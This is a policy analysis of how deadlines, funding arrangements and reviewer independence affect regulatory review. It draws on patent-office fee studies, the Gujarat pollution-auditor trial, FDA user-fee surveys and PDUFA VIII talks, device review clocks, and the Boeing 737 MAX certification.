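These effects are small and persuasive only if the kitchens visited late in the day were no cleaner than those visited early. Claims about the resulting harm need more caution. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports that better scheduling could spare Americans 19 million foodborne illnesses and nearly 51,000 hospital stays. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has estimated the national total at about 48 million illnesses a year. If the 19 million is also an annual figure, correcting a bias of a few percent would prevent about 40 percent of all cases, which is very hard to believe.

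In drug regulation, the closest parallel to these restaurant inspections is the factory inspection, where one or two people have to notice a problem while they are there. A tired afternoon matters little in a review that takes a team ten months. The study also adds to the evidence from December drug approvals that people rush even without a formal deadline. These inspectors wanted to go home, so giving them more days per restaurant wouldn't necessarily help, but scheduling the riskiest kitchens first might.

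### An office that earns more when it grants

The patent office also provides evidence on fees. Before 1991, fees covered about half of its costs. That year Congress raised them by roughly 70 percent and made the office almost entirely dependent on them.

Patent applicants' examination fees don't cover the cost of examination. They covered less than a third of it in 2010, and Wasserman later testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that they still covered less than half. The patent office makes up the difference with fees it collects only if it grants the patent. The owner pays one fee when the patent issues and renewal fees every few years to keep it in force.

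Frakes and Wasserman (2013), in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, asked whether this arrangement made the office more willing to grant patents. Grants might have risen after 1991 because applications improved, so they compared patents that bring in more money with patents that bring in less. Owners renew about 94 percent of semiconductor patents at the four-year mark but only 62 percent of patents on amusement devices. Large companies also pay twice the fees of small ones. If money influenced decisions, the grant rate should have risen most, or fallen least, for semiconductors and large companies.

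When two technologies differed by ten points in their renewal rates, the grant rate of the one with more renewals rose by 5.9 points relative to the other after 1991. Large applicants' grant rate rose by 6.4 points relative to that of small ones. Neither gap had been widening before the reform. The estimates could still be wrong if something else after 1991 favoured both semiconductors and large companies. They also show only that the office's decisions shifted towards profitable patents, not how many extra patents it granted in total.

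Frakes and Wasserman also found that the shift was larger when the office was short of money, which they measured by comparing its expected income from existing patents with the cost of its backlog. They conclude that the office favoured profitable patents when it needed the revenue to keep going, and wasn't trying to maximise its budget.

Their evidence for this conclusion is weaker. From 1991 to 2003, Congress withheld part of the fees, so the office had less to gain from a grant. They estimate that large applicants had an advantage of about 3 points in those years and 12 points afterwards. The periods of financial strain and withheld fees overlap, so their effects are hard to separate. When they included both in the same model, the office's finances no longer had a significant effect on the gap between technologies, but still affected the gap between large and small applicants.

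The FDA mostly lacks the incentive that Frakes and Wasserman found, because its fee income barely depends on how many drugs it approves.

Their result is still a warning about pooled fees. Patent examiners are salaried, and applicants can't choose or pay their own examiners. The office's decisions tilted toward approval anyway, because the pool grew only when the office granted a patent. An agency funded from a pool stays independent only if its income doesn't depend on its decisions.

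In a proposal for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, Frakes and Wasserman recommend restructuring the fees so that the office is less likely to run short of money and, if it does run short, gains less from granting patents. They also recommend giving examiners more time and limiting how often an applicant can refile for the same invention.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

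Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's air and water. The factory chose and paid the auditor and could hire a different one next time. Neither patent study tested the effects of letting the company under review hire the reviewer.

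The state pollution board certified auditors every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, some auditors were probably making up their readings. Factories could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while an honest audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees.

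In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution board to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly assigned 233 to the new rules for two years, and left 240 under the old ones.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
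| Who pays, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeat 20 percent of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

To measure false reporting, Duflo and colleagues also sent engineers to repeat readings at some of the plants under the old system. Of the original readings there, 29 percent falsely showed that the plant met the legal standard. Many of the false figures were just under the limit, where they would look plausible. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance were 80 percent less common.

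Nine auditing firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These same firms reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most. An accurate report could also hurt these plants the most, since the pollution board kept its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off a plant's electricity, for serious violations.

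Plants were randomly assigned to the new rules, so this is much stronger evidence than any comparison of drug approvals. But about 30 percent of plants submitted no audit in a given year, though the proportion was similar in both groups. Duflo and colleagues also chose the old-system plants for repeat readings partly to cover auditors who worked under both sets of rules, so the 29 percent may not be exact for all plants.

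### Which of the changes mattered

Every plant in the new system got all the changes, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If the auditor's fee is generous but nobody checks the readings, a plant can still bribe him. If engineers check the readings but the plant chooses its auditor, auditors can still win work by being known as lenient. If an official assigns the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, the auditor may not take the measurements.

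Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that it improved reporting further. But that comparison wasn't randomised, and auditors may also have been getting used to the checks.

The trial therefore gives good support for random assignment and pooled payment as parts of a package that also included repeat measurements and almost doubled the fee. A regulator that adopted only those two measures would be relying on the argument for them rather than on the trial. The old system already had certification, compulsory rotation and the threat of being struck off, so its failure suggests that milder remedies can fall short.

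The main difference between expert review of a new product and a pollution audit is that the review is harder to check. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar number, but two competent reviewers can read the same clinical trial and honestly disagree about whether four liver cases are a warning. Paying reviewers for agreement might therefore mainly teach them to give conventional answers. Checks could still cover the more factual parts of the job, such as whether the reviewer ran the tests she reported and whether another team gets the same results from them.

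Another way to check reviewers is to plant something for them to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) in which the person paying for the monitoring secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. In an expert review, that could mean inserting a known fault into some of the material. This would show whether reviewers catch familiar kinds of faults, but a new product may fail in a way nobody thought to plant.

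Gujarat's auditors were also selling false numbers, a cruder bias than I would expect from a scientist with a reputation to protect. Credit ratings are a closer comparison because they are judgements about the future. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The study was not an experiment, but it suggests that payers can influence professional opinions as well as reported measurements.

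Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable reviewers. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms able to take the same standard samples, and more volunteered than the trial could use. If only three teams in the world understand a product, picking one at random could give the job to the least suitable. An independent body could instead choose the best-qualified team, which would still stop the company from shopping for a lenient reviewer. However, the Gujarat trial didn't test this approach, and the independent body would also need protection from the company.

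## What surveys and programme records show about drug and device review

Drug reviewers have described how deadlines affect their work, and the FDA publishes records of its decisions and of its negotiations with the industry. Nobody has randomly assigned deadlines to drug reviewers the way Duflo and colleagues assigned new rules to pollution auditors.

### What reviewers reported in 2003

The most detailed survey came ten years after user fees began. The head of the FDA's drug centre asked the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the department's internal watchdog, to examine how the centre managed its reviews. The inspector general's report, *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), draws on a survey of all the centre's reviewers and division directors, about 80 interviews with its officials, and the files of the 15 novel drugs it approved in fiscal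 2001.

Of those who answered, 58 percent thought six months was too short for a priority review, while 25 percent thought ten months was too short for a standard one. Among people who had worked at the FDA for at least five years, 40 percent said the process had become worse at allowing in-depth, science-based review, and they mainly blamed a lack of time. Eighteen percent of respondents had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approval, despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality.

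The gap between 58 and 25 percent shows that many respondents objected only to the shorter deadline. This suggests that they were judging how long the work takes, since someone who dislikes deadlines in general would probably have objected to both.

The inspectors received 401 answers. According to PEER, a campaign group for public employees, they had polled 846 people, which makes the response rate about 47 percent. Reviewers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But even if nobody who didn't reply had ever felt pressure to approve a drug, the 18 percent of respondents who had would be about 72 people, or one in twelve of everyone polled.

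The drug centre's own survey, which had a 72 percent response rate from a random sample of 188 reviewers, provides a partial check. In it, 60 percent said they lacked time for professional development, compared with 59 percent in the inspectors' survey. The lower response rate in the inspectors' survey doesn't seem to have distorted the result, at least on this question.

The inspectors and PEER described the same answers very differently.

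| Subject of the question | How the inspectors reported it | How PEER reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether final decisions adequately assess safety | 64% confident | 36% not at all or only somewhat confident |
| Whether labels adequately address safety | 70% confident | 30% not at all or only somewhat confident |
| Whether the FDA adequately monitors drugs on sale | 66% somewhat or not at all confident | 66% "lacked confidence" |

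Both versions are selective. PEER also reports that only 13 percent were completely confident in the safety decisions, so about half of the respondents must have chosen an answer between "completely" and "somewhat". The inspectors counted these people as confident, while PEER counted people who were somewhat confident in the monitoring of drugs on sale as lacking confidence.

In interviews, reviewers told the inspectors that they did not believe they were ignoring important data to meet the goals. Their answers give some reassurance about deliberate shortcuts but little evidence about missed dangers, because a reviewer who has overlooked a pattern in liver results doesn't know she has overlooked it.

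### What the files and meetings added

The inspectors concluded that the FDA and companies rushed to finish drug labels. For the 15 drugs they examined, companies submitted 27 percent of labelling amendments in the last 14 days of the review. This figure only weakly supports their conclusion, because the two sides can't settle a label until reviewers have read most of the evidence. Even if they negotiated steadily over the final eight weeks, a quarter of the amendments would arrive in the last two. The inspectors also observed that talks could continue until the day of approval, which is stronger support.

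Reviewers may also have become less willing to voice disagreement. The inspectors found only one documented disagreement in the 15 files. In their survey, 21 percent of respondents said the FDA allowed differing scientific opinions to a small extent or not at all, and in the drug centre's own survey a third did not feel comfortable expressing them. The inspectors suggested that reviewers feared slowing the process down. Some may have feared their managers for reasons unrelated to speed, and the survey results don't distinguish between these explanations. Managers also said the goals discouraged them from calling advisory committee meetings, which take about two months to plan and hold.

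Specialists used to read an application one after another. A shared deadline gave them a reason to read it at the same time, and they began to talk to each other more. A physician who learns about an odd laboratory result in month three still has time to act on it. User fees also made review deeper by paying for computer systems that let reviewers analyse a company's data themselves, when previously they might have had to ask the company for the analysis.

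Meetings with companies took up a lot of staff time. The drug centre held 1,021 formal meetings in fiscal 2001, and the FDA estimated that a typical one took between 124 and 543 staff hours, for a total of roughly 127,000 to 554,000 hours. If the centre's roughly 1,450 drug-review staff each worked 1,500 hours a year, meetings took between 6 and 25 percent of their time.

Some of those hours helped safety, because most of the meetings took place before the company applied, when it could still change its trials. In one meeting that the inspectors watched, a company proposed testing a sample of its trial patients for toxic effects, and the FDA encouraged it to test all of them. A longer review after the company applies can't make up for tests that were never run.

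Poor applications took up time as well. The 15 drugs had 679 amendments, or about 45 each, although the inspectors give the average as 38. Ninety percent of FDA respondents said they spent time reorganising companies' data. The FDA could have refused to accept the worst applications, but the share it refused fell from 17 percent in 1993 to 4 percent in 2000. Better advice to companies may explain part of that fall, though one reviewer thought the agency was too kind.

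### The request for a longer clock

The inspectors recommended that the FDA consider allowing one or two more months for standard reviews and for any review that used an advisory committee. This was odd, because far more people in their survey had complained about priority reviews, which would have received extra time only if they used a committee.

The FDA broadly agreed with the recommendations, but its commissioner, Mark McClellan, was cautious about extending reviews. California Healthline's *HHS OIG Says FDA Should Take Longer To Review New Prescription Drugs* quotes him as saying that the value of an extension "must always be balanced against the perception" that the FDA was slowing down. He was worried about how longer reviews would look, and theorists of deadlines expect this kind of pressure when the public can see lateness more easily than error.

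The inspectors' report was also badly timed. It came out in March 2003, six months after a new five-year agreement had begun. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures* for fiscal 2003 to 2007 had already set the review goals at ten months for standard drugs and six for priority drugs. Reviewers of novel drugs didn't get two more months until the 2012 renewal, which included priority drugs and so went further than the inspectors had suggested for them. The 58 percent who found six months too short were judging a deadline that no longer applies to novel drugs.

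### Evaluations that did not check the reviews

The inspectors did not examine whether the FDA's decisions were scientifically sound, and they said they neither had nor sought evidence of harm to public health. But they recommended that the FDA assess whether reviewers had been able to work in depth on recent reviews.

Consultants later evaluated the first review cycle of 77 novel drugs submitted between fiscal 2002 and 2004. Their report to the FDA covers management and procedure, and was not meant to judge the underlying science or the quality of the specialists' reviews. They suggested ways to review more efficiently and communicate better, which might raise the share of drugs approved in the first cycle.

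When GAO asked about problems with drug review in 2012, industry groups complained that reviews were unpredictable and inconsistent, and consumer groups said the FDA did not give enough assurance that approved drugs were safe and effective. The FDA can answer the first complaint with its records of dates and letters, but to answer the second it would need to know how good its reviews are.

The FDA could test whether extra time deepens review by giving two new teams the original files for a sample of past drugs, without telling them what happened later. One team would have the same number of hours as the original reviewers, and the other would have twice as many. If the team with more time found important problems that the others missed, the FDA would have direct evidence of what the extra time adds. This would be expensive, and reviewers might recognise a famous drug, but it would measure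 review depth much better than asking reviewers whether they felt hurried.

### Paying for safety after approval

For the first ten years, the FDA could spend user fees on reviewing drugs but not on monitoring them once they were on sale. The third version of the Act, which took effect in October 2002, allowed some spending on monitoring. The restriction had encouraged the FDA to build up its review work but not its monitoring. In the inspectors' survey, reviewers were much less confident in the monitoring of drugs on sale than in the decisions to approve them.

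The restriction was awkward because a reviewer with a deadline can leave a question until after approval. The FDA may approve a drug on condition that the company runs another study. By February 2002, companies had completed 882 of the about 2,400 studies they had committed to. Some of the others were probably not due yet. Reviewers also told the inspectors that they often didn't know which studies to ask for.

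Fees now pay for a good deal of safety work, including Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring the safety of drugs on sale. But the fees haven't solved the problem of unfinished studies. In September 2026, KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* reported that FDA data listed hundreds of required studies of drugs and devices as delayed, some by more than a decade.

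One of them concerns Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. FDA experts argued against approving it, partly because the company had supplied limited safety data. The FDA approved it in 2021 and required a 300-patient safety study that would assess liver damage, among other things. By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

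A spokesperson for the health department told KFF Health News that studies can run late for legitimate reasons and that a delay is not evidence of an unresolved safety problem. That is fair for any one study, but when hundreds are late, it is harder to defend a quick approval by saying that the company will answer the remaining questions later.

The FDA may soon have to rely more on such studies. In February 2026, its leaders announced that they would normally require one clinical trial for approval instead of two. They argued that even several trials can lead to a wrong conclusion. But an application with one trial will usually include fewer patients, so reviewers will have fewer chances to see a rare side effect, however long they spend on it.

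### Who sets the goals

The FDA and the industry finished negotiating the next drug agreement, PDUFA VIII, in spring 2026. The published minutes are brief, and the FDA wrote them, but they record who was present when the two sides settled particular terms.

One new term lets the FDA postpone a goal date when a factory inspection finds problems. According to the FDA's minutes of 3 March 2026, FDA and industry representatives agreed on a maximum extension of three months. Both sides thought the FDA should use it only when it needs the time to move an application towards approval in the first cycle. According to the FDA's minutes of 5 March 2026, they also discussed allowing only one extension per application, "to prevent abuse of the process."

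The FDA met with patient and consumer groups on 27 March 2026 to discuss the manufacturing proposals and gather their views. By then, the FDA and the industry had agreed on the three-month limit.

A company needs the FDA's permission before making certain changes to how it manufactures an approved drug. The FDA proposed a three-month review goal for urgent requests, such as those that would relieve a drug shortage, and an eight-month goal for requests that required a foreign inspection. Industry representatives did not agree, saying they saw too little benefit over the existing arrangement. In August, the FDA published a proposed letter that kept the existing goals for manufacturing changes.

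The FDA asked for more time for some of its work, and the companies it regulates rejected the request. The FDA could in theory have refused to sign, but most of its drug reviewers' pay depends on renewal of the user-fee programme. The industry may also have had good reasons to object, since a longer goal for foreign inspections could delay useful changes at safe factories. The minutes don't show what else the FDA offered or withdrew.

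About forty people from patient, consumer and research organisations attended a two-hour meeting on 20 April. The FDA's minutes from April 2026 show that they asked for goals on safety and effectiveness as well as efficiency. They also objected that the agreement had no public health measures to show whether the fees were producing faster and safer drugs. Some criticised the FDA for excluding independent researchers from planned technical meetings with companies about Sentinel. The FDA told them that negotiations were nearly complete. At the next meeting, a half-hour session on 20 May, it confirmed that negotiations had ended, according to the May 2026 minutes.

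These groups had some influence on less central matters, or at least got some of what they wanted. The FDA confirmed that its workshops on rare diseases would stay open to the public, and it has promised to publish examples of how patients' experiences affected its decisions. The goals that determine how long reviewers have are unchanged.

Safety goals would be hard to write well. Withdrawals are too rare to use as an annual target. A target for fewer boxed warnings would be worse, because the FDA could meet it by warning doctors less often. A better goal might be to re-review a fixed number of past applications each year and publish the results, which would reward the FDA for looking for mistakes.

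### The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032

The FDA released the proposed PDUFA VIII commitment letter in August 2026. It would leave the review goals for new drugs unchanged but add a new extension, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). After inspecting a factory, the FDA would tell the company if the problems it found might lead to a rejection. The company could then ask for a meeting and present its corrections. The FDA would try to decide by the original date, but could choose to extend it once, by three months.

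This should prevent some pointless rejections. A company that can fix a ventilation fault in ten weeks would no longer have to wait for a rejection letter, resubmit and start a new review period. Reviewers might also be less tempted to overlook a fault when everything else about a drug is ready.

But the extra time applies only to problems with the factory, so a physician who becomes suspicious about four liver cases in month nine can't use it. She couldn't use the existing extension for major amendments either, unless the company submitted something substantial.

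In the letter, the FDA also promises to give companies at least 60 days' notice when it needs to see the product being made during an inspection. Inspectors learn more from a running production line than from an idle one, but the notice gives the company two months to prepare. In Gujarat, by contrast, engineers repeated the auditors' readings without warning. Advance notice is probably sensible for checking whether a factory can make a drug properly, but it is a poor way to find out how the factory runs on an ordinary day.

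Another promise in the agreement addresses the hurried labels the inspectors noticed in 2003. The FDA would give companies its comments on the label one to two months before the goal date, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber, which represents American businesses, supports the agreement but complains that the FDA sends too many rejection letters for drugs it could eventually approve.

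That complaint assumes that the first rejection achieved nothing. If a company repairs its factory or reanalyses its data because of a rejection, and the FDA then approves the drug, the rejection may have done what it should. Anyone who calls it avoidable would have to show that the FDA could have got the same correction without it. The new meetings about factories may make such corrections possible without a rejection in some cases.

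The FDA would also pay outside experts to study first-cycle reviews. *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, gives deadlines of March 2030 for an interim report and March 2032 for the final one. The experts would recommend ways to reduce rejections, missed goal dates and extensions. A fall in all three could mean that companies were submitting better applications, or that reviewers were raising fewer objections. The experts could distinguish between these explanations only if they also examined the quality of the reviews.

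The agreement would lower the programme's base revenue by about $48 million, roughly 3 percent of this year's figure. According to Akin Gump, administrative savings would remove $56 million and new posts would add back about $8 million. The FDA would have to reserve enough money to restore staffing to its fiscal 2025 level. From 2030, it could reduce revenue further if consultants found that the programme had become more efficient. Reviewers would lose nothing if those savings came from simpler paperwork, but the FDA could lose money for doing less thorough reviews if the consultants counted shorter reviews as savings.

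The public could comment until 16 October 2026, and the FDA must consider the comments before it sends Congress its final proposals.

### Reviews after the 2025 layoffs

In April 2025 the FDA began laying off 3,500 people, but that September it was still on course to meet most of its review goals. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) counted 85 decisions in the first half of 2025 and 79 in the first half of 2026, a small drop, while approvals of novel drugs rose from 19 to 26.

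These figures may take a long time to reflect the loss of staff. Steven Grossman, a consultant, told BioSpace that decisions are "lagging indicators" of the agency's performance. He also suggested that the layoffs may have raised the number of decisions in early 2025, because staff tried to finish the work they already had. This resembles the rush before holidays that Cohen and colleagues found, though Grossman did not measure the effect he described.

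Goal dates can also hide a shortage of staff. Fierce Biotech's *Praxis faces FDA decision delay as analysts point finger at agency layoffs* (2026) reports that the FDA was due to decide on relutrigine, a drug for severe childhood epilepsies, on 27 September. Praxis, the drug's developer, sent the FDA additional analyses that it described as minor. The FDA classed them as a major amendment and moved the goal date to 27 December, so a decision by then will still count as meeting the goal.

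Analysts at the bank TD Cowen blamed the layoffs for this delay, but the cause is uncertain because reviewers may have needed the time to check the new analyses. The evidence is more direct for Ekterly, the drug that the FDA approved half a month late in 2025. Its maker, KalVista, said the FDA had blamed "heavy workload and limited resources".

Extensions and late decisions are not necessarily bad for safety. A short-staffed agency may need three more months to review an application thoroughly, and may be cutting corners if it still meets every deadline. After a sudden loss of staff, a perfect on-time record would be more worrying than a few delays. Alongside the usual performance tables, the best figures to watch would be the hours spent on each application and the reviewers' experience.

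The FDA is trying to hire again. In June 2026 an official said it wanted about 2,200 people and had secured 600. In November, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 jobs were still open. New reviewers take up their colleagues' time while they learn, so staff numbers will recover before expertise does.

### Decisions in one or two months

While short of staff, the FDA has also been running a pilot scheme called the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. A company that receives a voucher can expect a decision in one to two months, compared with ten months or more for a standard drug.

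If each person works 125 hours a month, the time allowed determines how many people an average novel-drug application needs.

| Time for the review | Full-time staff needed for 7,849 hours |
|---|---|
| Ten months | 6 |
| Two months | 31 |
| One month | 63 |

An agency could assemble 31 people for an important drug, but only by taking them off other applications, so a hurried voucher review might also harm the reviews of drugs without vouchers. And 63 people can't do everything in one month that six can do in ten months, because some steps have to follow others.

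Two months may be enough to finish a voucher review if the company submits its factory data and draft label well before the clock starts and reviewers already know the trials from earlier meetings. In that case, the official review time is short partly because the FDA starts counting after some of the work is done. Comparing official times alone would therefore exaggerate the difference between voucher and ordinary reviews. To compare them properly, researchers would need the total hours spent on each review and the date reviewers received each part of the file.

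### Medical devices and the stopped clock

Most medical devices that need the FDA's permission reach the market by a shorter route than drugs. The company shows that its device, such as a new model of infusion pump, is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days. A high-risk device, such as an artificial heart valve, needs its own evidence of safety and effectiveness, and the FDA has 180 days to decide, or longer if it consults an advisory committee.

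Unlike the FDA's clock for drugs, both of these clocks stop while the company answers questions. Suppose a reviewer spends 60 days on a pump and then sends the company questions. The company takes 120 days to answer, and the reviewer needs another 25 to decide. The FDA has met its goal because only 85 days count, although the whole process took 205.

The pause keeps an applicant's delays from counting against the reviewer, but a reviewer who has fallen behind by day 80 can also request more information to stop the clock while she catches up. This makes the number of questions, a common proxy for review depth, hard to interpret for devices, because a long list might come from a careful reviewer or from one who was running late.

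Stopping the review clock while companies answered questions hid delays, so the FDA and the device industry added goals for the average total time to a decision, including the time companies spend on their answers. Unnecessary questions now make the agency's average worse, but so do necessary questions to a slow company. Total-time goals therefore remove one way of avoiding a deadline but add some pressure not to ask questions. An average is less strict than a deadline for each device, because the FDA can spend longer on a difficult device if it finishes easier ones early.

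More time would not fix every weakness in device review. A reviewer on the 90-day clock mainly has to decide whether a new pump is equivalent to an older one. If the older pump has an undiscovered fault, even a thorough reviewer may correctly find the two equivalent and clear a new pump with the same fault. A later recall would be better evidence of a weakness in the legal test than of a careless review. Recalls also range from lethal faults to misprinted packaging, and people are more likely to notice problems in widely used devices. Counting recalls without allowing for these differences would be a poor test of whether the clock is too short.

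The device programme, MDUFA, is due for renewal at the same time as the drug programme. The FDA's minutes of 11 March 2026 describe negotiations over the next version, MDUFA VI. The industry wanted regular reports on how many people work in each office of the device centre, so that it could check whether the FDA had made the hires that the fees were meant to pay for. The FDA agreed, but hesitated when the industry also asked for figures on smaller units. The public largely shares the industry's interest here, since both lose if the FDA collects money for reviewers and doesn't employ them.

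The FDA and device companies may have different interests in what happens after a device goes on sale. The FDA wanted to use fees to develop sources of real-world data, meaning information from ordinary medical care, which could help a company get a device approved but could also reveal that a device was failing. The industry asked for an assurance that the fees would pay only for uses before approval, a restriction similar to one Congress had relaxed for drugs more than twenty years earlier. The FDA replied that such uses would be the focus and offered to say so in the commitment letter.

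Patients and other outside groups had raised different concerns in February. They asked whether the FDA had the resources to evaluate complex devices that use artificial intelligence. They also wanted the agency to report on the quality of the data companies submit, and asked how that quality relates to the review goals. By the end of the March meeting, the two sides had agreed on proposals about consistent reviews, early advice to companies and the programme's finances, but were still discussing how much the FDA should report.

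## Official investigations of aircraft certification, and a fixed clock for reactors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft in the United States, has no equivalent of the FDA's goal dates. No law or commitment letter sets a deadline for its decision on a new airliner, and it loses no fees by deciding late. Its reviewers still work under time pressure, which is unusually well documented because two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

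Several official teams examined how the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) was written by the committee's Democratic staff, who collected about 600,000 pages of records. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) comes from an international panel of regulators and NASA specialists, who spent two weeks reviewing the certification files. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) compiled a timeline and followed it with an audit in 2021.

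These investigators could read emails and question engineers, so they could trace how one decision led to the next, which no study of approval dates can do. But their investigations began with a disaster. Nobody has searched the files of a safe airliner for the same signs of haste, so we don't know how often a rushed programme still produces a safe aircraft.

### Time pressure without a review clock

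Most of the pressure comes from the manufacturer's promises to its customers. Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, ordered 201 of the new planes in November 2011, two months before Boeing first applied to the FAA. Boeing was also racing Airbus, whose A320neo competed for the same buyers.

An application to certify an airliner also lasts only five years. A modified aircraft normally has to meet the safety rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies, with exceptions that let it keep to older ones. The time limit is meant to stop manufacturers from holding on to old rules indefinitely. If the aircraft isn't certified by then, the manufacturer has to apply again or accept a later application date, and newer rules may apply. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives Boeing's application date as 30 June 2012 (the inspector general dates the first application to January). The FAA certified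 the plane on 8 March 2017, less than four months before five years had passed from the June date. That timing alone doesn't show that anyone hurried to meet the deadline.

The FAA relies on delegation, under which selected employees of the manufacturer check the design on the agency's behalf. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, 25 of them engineers or technical project managers, while the Boeing organisation that did most of the certification work had 1,500.

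Taxes, mainly on air tickets and fuel, pay for most of the FAA's work, and the agency doesn't charge Boeing for reviewing an airliner. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency does charge applicants for certification. It also approved the MAX in 2017, relying largely on the FAA's findings, so the case can't be used to compare the two funding methods.

Because the FAA's review is funded by taxes, a large new application brings the agency no money to hire engineers. Taxes also covered only part of the review, since taxpayers paid the overseers but Boeing paid most of the people doing the checking. In that respect the arrangement was more like the old audit system in Gujarat than the FDA's system of pooled fees.

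### What the FAA reviewed, and what changed afterwards

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, placed differently on the wing, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS acted on a reading from one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On both flights that crashed, that sensor gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

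Boeing first designed MCAS for an extreme manoeuvre at high speed. In March 2016, well into the programme, it gave the software more power to move the tail at low speed, which is part of every ordinary flight. The FAA had mostly looked at the earlier, milder version.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes over 10 seconds to respond to unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and finds the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that Boeing shared the result |
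| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system | Does not make MCAS an area of emphasis |
| March 2016 | Managers approve the more powerful version | Hours later, agrees to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the change |
| June 2016 | Engineers question repeated activation and faulty sensor readings | Test pilots know of the change, but key certification engineers do not |
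| March 2017 | – | Certifies the aircraft |
| January 2019 | Answers detailed questions about MCAS | Holds its first detailed review, after the Lion Air crash |

The redesign should have prompted a review of the safety analysis. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or work out what would happen if one or more parts failed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the documents submitted for certification were not kept up to date with the design. Nobody had adequately rechecked the assumptions or identified how much the new version might add to the crew's workload.

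FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds. Boeing repeated that finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but it wasn't legally required to tell the FAA.

At first the FAA reserved the right to review MCAS itself. Late in the process it handed final approval back to Boeing, Insurance Journal (2020) reports. The January 2019 review came nearly 20 months after the plane entered service. The resulting draft report was still with FAA managers when the second plane crashed. They never finished it because they considered it "overtaken by events", according to Gates.

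### Who raised concerns

Several people asked the right questions about MCAS before the crashes. In 2015, one of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead the system. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS worked against the pilot, one of these representatives again raised concerns about faulty readings. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight the system and end up with the plane badly out of trim, which is close to what happened on both flights that crashed.

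None of these questions reached the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that at least four of the authorised representatives knew about the ten-second simulator result and did not report it. In a 2016 Boeing survey of such representatives, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. As with the FDA surveys, respondents may not be typical, but Boeing ran this survey and had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

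FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. The committee's clearest example concerns lightning protection on a different aircraft, the 787. Taxes paid these managers' salaries, so industry can evidently influence an agency even when user fees don't fund it.

### Schedule, delegation and withheld information

Much of the work on the 737 MAX was rushed, but haste may not fully explain the plane's failures. Senior Boeing managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the plane's electronics to save money, and considered cutting 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. The inspector general cited cases where Boeing managers pressed for a finding of compliance "without sufficient time to perform a review". FAA engineers also worked in a culture driven by certification schedules.

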